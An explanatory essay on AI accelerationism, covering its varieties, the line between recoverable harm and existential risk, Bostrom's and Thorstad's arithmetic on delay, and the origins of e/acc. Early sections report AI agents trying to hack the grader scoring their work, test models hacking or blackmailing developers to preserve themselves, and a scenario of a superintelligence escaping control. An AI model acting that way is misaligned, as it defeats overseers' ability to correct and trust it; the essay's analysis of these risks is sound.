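# AI accelerationism: its varieties, its claims, and the line between ordinary harm and existential risk

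## What accelerationists and their critics disagree about

Accelerationism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that faster development of AI is broadly good for the world. AI here means software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, reasoning, solving problems and, increasingly, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The word "accelerationism" is older than this debate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper hostile to the idea, defines it as the belief that the only way out of the troubles of capitalism and technology is to speed both up. In Silicon Valley the idea became "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates fast, unconstrained technological development. "Accelerationism" is also the name of a separate far-right doctrine whose followers hope to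 bring society down through terrorism.

Full accelerationists want developers to build AI, including the most capable systems, as fast as they can. Partial accelerationists also want most technology to advance faster and will accept a good deal of damage, but they make an exception for anything that could end humanity or permanently cripple it.

### Recoverable harm and existential risk

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. People would survive this and could then clean the machines, rewrite the software and change the rules. A harm is recoverable in this sense, however large it is, if humanity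 as a whole survives it and can still repair the damage, learn and go on. Many individual victims might never recover. For this reason, some researchers who study AI's present harms use "existential" more widely, to cover threats to the existence of particular people or communities (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*).

An existential risk, in the sense that matters for this debate, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The standard AI example involves superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined, in words that Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, quotes, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". (Some writers set the bar higher and mean an AI that outdoes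 all of humanity put together.)

The example also depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Amodei cites a 2026 failure in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears agents that are much more capable and no better aligned.

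*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes how such a failure could become permanent. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they are not neutral, but they report the argument clearly. In this scenario, developers build a superintelligence before they have solved alignment. It plans better than any human, so nobody can regain control of it or change its goals. Almost any goal requires energy and computing equipment, and the superintelligence eventually diverts resources that people need to live, perhaps by covering the planet's surface with data centres and power plants. In some versions, humans survive but are permanently subjugated. These outcomes also count as existential because irreversibility distinguishes existential disasters from others, a criterion that goes back to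 Bostrom's grading of disasters in the early 2000s.

A botnet and the loss of the planet may have the same cause. Amodei expects the damage from misaligned swarms to keep growing past the botnet stage if AI becomes more powerful without better guardrails.

### The range of positions

Marc Andreessen, who heads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is at one end of the debate. He condemns people who would slow AI down, including in the name of "tech ethics" or "risk management", and Prospect reports that he accuses them of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people, less energy and more suffering. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a reply to Andreessen's manifesto in late 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks AI calls for unique care. His programme, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, would speed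 up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers.

Bostrom (2026) proposes a different exception, based on timing. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2023 that "we need to shut it all down" (quoted in Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*).

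| Position | Would speed up | Would hold back | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration | All AI, including the most capable systems | Nothing | Marc Andreessen |
| Acceleration with exceptions by technology | Defences against disease, cyberattack, physical attack and disinformation | Superintelligent AI | Vitalik Buterin |
| Fast development with a pause before deployment | Research up to AGI | Full deployment, for a short time | Nick Bostrom |
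| Slowdown or ban | Alignment research and outside checks on AI companies | Capability gains in the strongest models, or all work towards superintelligence | Dario Amodei (slowdown), Eliezer Yudkowsky (ban) |

The last row covers a wide range of positions. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he expects progress "will still seem fast". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The philosopher Toby Ord says in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded the same month, that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible.

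People also disagree about the labels. eNCA's explainer *Doomers and boosters* (September 2026) lists Amodei among the "doomers". Earlier that year, in *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom called both Amodei and Bostrom accelerationists and described accelerationism as abhorrent. Amodei called for a slowdown only after Haggstrom wrote, which explains part of the difference. The rest arises because people judge Amodei against their own positions. He builds frontier AI while warning about it, which looks reckless to those who want development to stop and timid to those who want no limits.

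The table leaves out one large group. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, sorts the debate into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars, who put AI's present harms first. Bristow and colleagues describe a similar camp, concerned with bias, inequality and the treatment of workers. Its members mostly think the chance of an uncontrollable AI is negligible. They agree with Andreessen about extinction but about almost nothing else, so doubting existential risk does not by itself make someone an accelerationist.

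### What "accelerate" can mean

A person who says "accelerate" may be answering any of three questions, and the answers do not stand or fall together.

One question is whether AI progress should be faster than it is now. Accelerationism, taken literally, is the view that it should, and speeding it up would require action such as more funding, more power stations and fewer permit requirements.

A person can oppose slowing AI development and still be content with its present speed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took roughly this position in September 2026. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) reports that he rejected the call for a slowdown, said AI safety needs no new laws, and advised companies to move ahead quickly and pause if they find that they have lost control or that a product is unsafe. Others oppose a slowdown because they distrust whoever would control it, a reason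 that does not depend on AI being harmless. Justen reports that accelerationists fear governments will use AI rules to gain Orwellian powers and established companies will use safety talk to shut out smaller rivals.

Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A government could fund AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, while restraining general-purpose agents. Whether such a government is for or against acceleration depends on the technology.

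People often treat an argument about one of these questions as if it answered another. Accelerationists often point out that societies adapt to a new technology as it spreads. That is a fair reason to release AI gradually instead of banning it, but a poor reason to go faster, because adapting takes time and a faster pace leaves less of it. Another argument against a pause, that people die each year a cure is delayed, does support going faster. People also die waiting for cures at the present pace, so anyone who opposes a pause on that ground alone should want AI to develop faster than it does now.

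### The disputes behind the positions

People disagree about how large AI's benefits will be. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, so he knows personally what a delay can mean. Amadori and colleagues describe a more modest school, whose members compare AI to electricity or the microchip; they expect it to be very useful but not a break with history. On this view, a delay would sacrifice less, but there is also less to fear. Benefit and danger tend to rise together in these forecasts, because a system that could transform medicine in a decade could also do great damage. Anyone who expects the cures but no danger needs a further reason to think that people will stay in control.

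Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe vary enormously. Those listed by Amadori and colleagues, most of them from 2024 or earlier, range from above 95% for Yudkowsky, through 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Amodei (who includes deliberate misuse), to zero for Yann LeCun. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their research, so expertise does not settle the matter. The estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they differ so much because people reject different steps of the argument. Some sceptics hold that current methods will not reach AGI without major scientific breakthroughs. That position has become harder to defend, since Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Many heads of AI companies accept that superintelligence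 is near and that an unaligned one would escape control, but expect a solution in time. Test results cited by Amadori and colleagues, from Anthropic and from the independent group Palisade Research, weigh against that expectation. AI systems in those tests hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, though they were too weak to succeed outside a laboratory.

One disagreement is over whether delay would lower the danger, which depends on when the delay comes and what people do with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could barely act in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

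Whether delaying superintelligence reduces existential risk also depends on the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reasons that a superintelligence could protect humanity from most other existential risks, such as engineered pathogens, so waiting for it prolongs exposure to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building superintelligence now carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, that ten more years of alignment work would cut this to 15%, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove the other dangers. Building it now gives humanity an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the other dangers carry a 2% chance of destroying humanity during the ten years, waiting raises the 80% to about 83% (0.98 × 0.85), but if they carry an 8% chance, waiting lowers it to about 78% (0.92 × 0.85). McAleese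 adds complications on the AI side, including a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during a pause and AI then advances suddenly when work resumes. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People who agree on all of these figures can still disagree about whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom adopts this view for the sake of his analysis. Since all of these people will die without great advances in medicine, he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Extinction would prevent any of them from living, while bringing AI forward by some years mainly helps those alive today,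 so on this view even a small cut in the risk can justify a long wait.

Most full accelerationists do not enter this last dispute, because they deny the risk. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Others accept the risk. In a comment under *Winning the power to lose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Kaufman says that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of an aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even with utopia as the likely alternative. Another commenter replies that accelerationism is still closely associated with low estimates of the risk, which seems right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* describes a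 rarer and stranger kind of acceptance, in which strict followers of e/acc have no reason to mind machines replacing humanity, because they value growth and intelligence regardless of who carries them. Most people who use the label, however, are simply optimists about technology.

Partial accelerationists think existential risk is real and refuse to accept it for the sake of speed. They tolerate other damage because they expect survivors to learn from it and do better, which nobody could do after extinction or permanent subjugation. But they can only act on this exception if they can tell the two kinds of harm apart before either happens.

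## 1996 to 2013: from hurrying superintelligence to putting safety first

In the 1990s the people most eager for superintelligence were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Many of them looked forward to a "Singularity", the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones and the future becomes unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea popular. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called the creation of such minds imminent. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a 2010 talk, he stood by his earlier estimate that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

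Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants all work on superintelligence shut down, was among the most impatient for it in the late 1990s. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he describes reading a passage of Vinge in a library book and deciding on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. At seventeen, in a message to a transhumanist mailing list headed *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, in the thread *Re: Singularity-worship*, he argued with a member who thought there would be no Singularity and that a better future would take critical thinking and hard work.

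### Why the young Yudkowsky wanted AI first

Part of Yudkowsky's reason was a general faith in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of several autobiographical essays he wrote in 2008, he recalls his father's joke that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. He backs the joke with an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. Hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good drug, unlike the victims of a bad one.

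He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he also believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would know what was right better than people do. If that were true, there would be no need to align it, and every year of delay would be a loss.

Yudkowsky's urgency came from a debate in 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, then-hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said defence against such machines would be easy. Yudkowsky answered that diamond walls do not stop nuclear weapons, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the argument he had realized for the first time that all of humanity could die. He did not reconsider his other plans. He still wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, now with the added reason that it had to arrive before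 nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a schedule. He guessed that, at the current pace, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 or earlier, AI around 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so AI had to arrive first, a decade sooner than it otherwise would. He thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. His announcement of the plan, posted on 1 January 2000, gave 2010 as the target date; the plan itself adds that 2005 would be better. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out dumber than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China if American law obstructed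 it.

The plan contains an early version of the distinction between recoverable harm and existential risk. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and so permanently prevents the Singularity. He thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and set humanity back ten to fifty years, though he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. Unemployment troubled him much less: "Jobs get lost. It happens."

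A distinction that people now use to argue for caution about AI began as part of his case for speed. It supported speed because he thought nearly all of the irreversible danger came from nanotechnology and almost none from AI. But within three years he had decided that the AI would have killed everyone by itself, and nanotechnological weapons did not arrive by 2010 or by 2020.

### How he changed his mind

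Yudkowsky's account of the reversal comes from 2008, and he warns in it that he is unsure of the order of events. His first, small doubt came in 2000, when he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if it turned out that nothing mattered morally. He took the doubt seriously and tried to work out how a programmer would write a fallback morality into a machine. For the first time, he had to think about the details without assuming that intelligence would make the machine good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out his designs for a benevolent AI soon afterwards, but he still regarded the work as a precaution.

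The larger change came in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome with no mind behind it. Natural selection also produces highly specific results without thinking. Comparing both with human intelligence led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. On this view, a system's ability to steer the future is separate from the outcome it steers towards, so a very capable system can steer towards anything. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity by turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

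In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes deciding, late that year, that he had to stop. He had built careful arguments for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but he saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce it. AI developers still argue that if a careful team slows down, a careless one will win. He gave up that argument too, because a team can beat every rival and still kill everybody.

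Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know the plan leads to a good outcome. Legg's point is a fair objection to one team slowing down alone. But it gives no reason to think the winner of the race would survive, and it could just as well support an agreement to slow all the teams at once.

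Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, changed with him. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about the Singularity. By the time of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Anna Salamon and others, its aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from self-improving machines. His views on other technology changed much less. In 2008 he still thought overcautious regulators did more harm than good, and still quoted the drug-approval figures. Together, these views were roughly partial accelerationism, though nobody yet called them that.

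His change of mind shows how much his case for speed had depended on one unexamined premise, that a smarter machine would be a better one. But one man's change of mind is not evidence about AI, and he had no working system before or after it.

### Bostrom's grid

Nick Bostrom was thinking about the same dangers more systematically. He announced a draft of *Existential Risks* on the transhumanists' mailing list in May 2001 and published the paper in 2002. It sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. An existential risk is both global and terminal. These categories don't depend on probability, so an existential risk can be too unlikely to worry about.

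Ageing spoils this neat scheme. It affects everyone and kills nearly everyone who does not die of something else first, so it looks global and terminal, yet humanity carries on. As IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* explains, this is why Bostrom later added a level for harms that reach across generations. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has five levels of scope, running up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and "crushing" means death or a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Four familiar harms fall on the later grid roughly like this:

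| Harm | Scope | Severity | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | Personal | Crushing | No |
| Global recession | Global | Endurable | No |
| Severe climate change | Trans-generational | Endurable for most, crushing for many | Only if it ruins humanity's prospects for good |
| Human extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes |

A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it began without bloodshed, but a war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom allows for several bloodless cases. Civilisation might stagnate for ever, reach technological maturity in a badly flawed form, or reach maturity and then ruin itself.

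The grid's weakness is that it sorts outcomes, while people have to make decisions about causes. Carbon emissions could lead to a hot but manageable century or, conceivably, to a collapse with no recovery, so they belong in several boxes, as does misaligned AI. Bostrom's definition also covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes more than humanity. A machine civilisation that replaced people and flourished might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe, which suits those e/acc followers who would not mind being replaced.

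### Ord's definition, and why he ranks climate change below AI

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave a shorter definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia, because each would close off the range of good futures open to humanity.

Ord applies this test and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He considers climate change a serious problem but has trouble finding a way it could end humanity's prospects altogether. The most extreme possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect that boils the oceans, and the research he reviews suggests that human emissions cannot set one off. Failed harvests, rising seas and water shortages could cause enormous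 suffering without making the planet uninhabitable. He argues that some coastal and high regions would stay cool enough to live in even after 20°C of warming. He leaves the risk above zero because scientists do not fully understand the feedbacks, and adds that a hotter world would be more dangerous in other ways, such as by making great-power war more likely.

Ord's reasoning about AI starts from researchers' estimate of roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. Humans control their own future because of their mental abilities, so Ord thinks it should not be shocking if more capable agents took that control away, particularly since nobody knew how to align them. McAleese points out that Ord's 10% estimate already accounts for a serious effort to prevent the disaster and would be higher without one.

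The hundredfold gap between these two numbers is uncertain, because climate scientists have physical models and a record of past warm periods to check them against, while Ord had nothing comparable for superintelligence. Only a large error would reverse their order, though, because the argument about climate is that one specific outcome is hard to reach by any known route, while the argument about AI is based on a fairly direct route.

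### "Astronomical Waste": the price of a year

If humanity's potential is what matters, then delay in using it is also a loss. Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate that loss in *Astronomical Waste*, and the first half of the paper reads like an extreme argument for acceleration.

Stars give off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each could support 10¹⁰ (ten billion) people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If a life lasts about a century, then for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, 10²³ people who could have lived never do. That is 10²¹ people for each year of delay, and more than ten trillion for each second.

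This is his cautious version. In the other, computers run simulated human minds. He assumes that the resources of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then hold 10³⁸ minds, and a year's delay would mean 10³⁶ fewer lives. On either version, settling space one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

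Bostrom then compares arriving late with never arriving. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can realistically delay technology by more than years or decades. Take a future of one billion years and use the cautious figures:

- The whole future holds 10²¹ lives a year for 10⁹ years, which is 10³⁰ lives.
- Cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of that, or 10²⁸ lives.
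- One year of delay loses 10²¹ lives.
- The cut is therefore worth 10²⁸ ÷ 10²¹ = 10⁷ years of delay, or ten million years.

Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies outlast a single billion. The number of people drops out of the sum. A reader who finds ten trillion lives a second absurd can put in a single planet with ten billion inhabitants, and as long as the future lasts equally long the answer stays the same. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. As a wiki entry on *astronomical waste* points out, Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.)

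The conclusion assumes that possible future people count, as they do on the impersonal view, and that their lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers the second assumption modest because most people think lives today are worth living. The conclusion also assumes that the future will be very long and that people alive now can change the risk. The calculation shows that safety is worth a great deal of delay. It does not show that delay produces safety, and it would favor hurrying if that were the safer course.

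### The same sum for people already alive

Bostrom repeats the argument under the person-affecting view. On this view, extinction would matter because it would cut short some six billion lives by an average of perhaps 40 years each, a loss he considers similar in scale to those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would therefore be one very important cause among several.

If technology to halt ageing arrives in time, some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the far future. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, and those who survive could gain billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore care about speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age before then will miss all of it. Bostrom did not calculate how to balance the risk of dying of old age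 against the risk of dying in a shared catastrophe, and returned to the question only in his 2026 paper.

Bostrom's "safety first" advice was therefore only for people who accept the impersonal view. Many people do not accept that view. The philosopher Jan Narveson put their intuition well in the 1970s when he said that he favoured making people happy and was neutral about making happy people.

The usual reply is that a strict person-affecting view has implications most people reject. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations it will have produced a different set of people, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. Nobody born in 2200 could complain that today's pollution had made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Most people still think it wrong to leave them a ruined planet, which suggests that possible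 people count for something. But this does not establish that they deserve the full and equal weight Bostrom gives them.

### Is the future long enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad, the most persistent critic of this style of argument, grants its moral premises but disputes its arithmetic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. Suppose every century carries the same chance of extinction and, if humanity survives it, adds the same amount of value. Removing this century's risk completely is then worth no more than one extra century of life, however high or low that risk was.

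Under his model, if the risk in each century is 1%, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. In Bostrom's trade-off between risk and delay, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to about 100 years, which is 1% of that time.

| Risk of extinction in each century | Expected length of the future | Delay that a one-point cut in this century's risk is worth |
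|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 5 | 500 years | 5 years |

Bostrom's astronomical ratio holds only if the future is almost free of risk. People who think the danger is high now, and expect it to stay high, have the least reason to expect such a future. Discounting also shrinks the ratio. Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of future goods, but if people value each year just 0.1% less than the year before, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth only about ten years of delay.

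Defenders of Bostrom answer that the risk will not stay constant. They say humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which it can destroy itself and lacks the wisdom or the means to prevent it. If it survives this period, by settling other planets or by building an aligned superintelligence that guards against everything else, they expect the risk per century to fall close to zero, so that a long future becomes likely again. Thorstad doubts both routes. Colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, and the idea of an AI guardian is a strong claim about a technology that does not exist. He also objects, in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, that such estimates assume people will fill all the space available, though birth rates in rich countries do not suggest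 they will.

Thorstad is right that the figure of ten million years should carry little weight, but the case for ranking safety above speed is stronger than the figure. Proposals to slow AI involve delays of months, or at most a decade or two. If the risk is 1% a century, a one-point cut is worth a hundred years of delay, far more than anyone proposes. The values of safety and speed come close only if the risk stays near one in five every century, and even then a cut of several points would justify waiting a decade.

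Another objection concerns tiny probabilities. In the 2013 paper Bostrom estimates that the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, so that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Few people would let a million die for a reduction that small, which nobody could measure and which might turn out to be an increase. Philosophers call this willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous benefits "fanaticism", and they have not agreed on how to avoid it. The objection is weaker for AI than for more exotic dangers, since anyone who accepts something like Ord's 10% does not think the risk is tiny. It still applies to individual projects, whose backers often cannot say whether their work reduces the risk at all.

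### Changing the order instead of the speed

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive rather than speeding up or slowing down all of them. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology to come before nanotechnology weapons spread. He argued that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably build it eventually, so permanent bans are likely to fail, but that governments and funders have more influence over which technologies come first.

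Yudkowsky had proposed a more modest version of this idea two years earlier. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he favoured speeding up the "right applications" of AI, meaning stabilising ones such as teaching software, and advised against hurrying those that would cause mass unemployment. He was concerned about an economic shock, which is a recoverable harm, whereas Bostrom applied the same method to extinction.

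It only works if people can tell the protective technology from the dangerous one. That is easy with vaccines but hard with superintelligence, which could be both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and engineered pathogens carry a 10% risk, which an aligned superintelligence would remove. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If the pathogens come first, humanity has to survive both risks, and its chance falls to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Bostrom accepted a version of this argument in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, with nanotechnology as the other danger, and concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do it with great care.

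This is Yudkowsky's 2000 argument, corrected to include a nonzero risk from AI. But it is an argument about whether superintelligence or the pathogens should come first. Slowing the pathogens until superintelligence arrives would gain the same eight points and leave more time to reduce the 20% risk from AI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, the longer humanity lives on only one planet, the more likely it is that an asteroid will hit it during that time. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Taking longer over the transition does not in itself increase the risk, and extra preparation may reduce it. People who fear state risks therefore have a reason to hurry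 towards anything that would end them, while fear of a step risk is a reason to take more time.

McAleese tried to quantify both the benefit and the risk of waiting. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He compared this with Ord's figure for all natural risks together, which is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001 of a percentage point a year. If natural disasters were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added.

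Humans are more dangerous than asteroids, so a fair comparison has to include human-caused risks such as war and engineered pandemics. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. That leaves less than ten percentage points for everything else, or under a tenth of a point a year if the risk is spread evenly across the century. On these figures, delaying AI by a year lowers the total risk if the extra year of alignment work reduces the risk from AI by more than a tenth of a point.

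McAleese's guess exceeds that threshold tenfold, but he says it is only a guess. A year's delay might achieve far less if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or if their systems are too weak to learn much from, as Amodei says was the case in 2023. The delay would also have to include careless developers. If only careful ones stopped, the world would face another year of state risk and gain little safety.

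## 2022: effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

The word "accelerationism" came from philosophers and cultural critics arguing about capitalism, not from the transhumanists. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, described capitalism as an autonomous force, something like an intelligence, that remakes society and overcomes its own limits when it intensifies. He expected advances in AI to end in the disintegration of the human species, and he did not consider this a reason to slow down.

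Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, coined the name. A left-wing version followed in 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto arguing that capitalism was holding technology back. They wanted the left to take over automation and computing to get beyond capitalism, and they criticized what they called "folk politics", a left attached to community, nature and limits.

E/acc kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and his willingness to see machines succeed people. It dropped his menace and the left's hope of leaving capitalism behind, and added a cheerful tone and an argument from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, treats the original movement as more or less finished and e/acc as evidence that its right-wing branch persists. The novelist William Gibson imagined corporations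 as thinking beings in a nightmare future, and Noys observes that e/acc presents the same picture as a promise. He also complains that the movement offers people a merger with technology instead of an answer about who controls it. This is a little unfair to e/acc's founders, who often discuss control and argue that nobody should have too much of it.

### How e/acc began

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, and four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter about it the same month. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke, and that several readers asked in response what e/acc was. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a lot about AI.

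In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and found a match, and Verdon confirmed online that he was Jezos.

In mid-2026, Guillaume Verdon explained his pseudonym and the movement's origins to the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers in the Manifold episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said that while working on secret projects at Google X, he felt watched and found that restrictions on his speech were starting to restrict his thinking. He chose a name that would make people suspect somebody at Amazon, and he wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his status. The founding documents grew out of long group conversations on Twitter. He wrote the main one in the two weeks before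 he started Extropic, a company that designs energy-efficient AI chips. He therefore has a financial stake in the growth of AI, as do many of the people he argues with.

Verdon also told Manifold that he made the persona extreme on purpose. He believed that Twitter's algorithm drives every debate towards two poles, so he took the pole opposite AI safety, regardless of where his own view fell between them. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, insisted that the movement wanted people to work on alignment, which he called "reliability engineering", and The New Atlantis describes both men as supporting this work when they were being serious. Their tweets are therefore a poor guide to what they believed, but the two men also wrote down their principles.

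### The argument in the founding notes

Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. It is a list of quick points, but it contains a fairly clear argument. Here "free energy" means energy that can still do useful work, and "entropy" is roughly the disorder that results once energy has spread out as waste heat.

1. Matter rearranges itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, a process called dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.
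2. Life and evolution are special cases. Living things replicate because more of them use up free energy faster, and intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it helps life find resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Variety and competition adapt better than central control. Nobody at the top can observe or model a chaotic society well enough to steer it, and one corrupt person there can damage everything below.
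5. People should therefore help the process to accelerate and follow the "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity".

E/acc also claims "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that its proponents do not mind whether intelligence runs on brains or machines.

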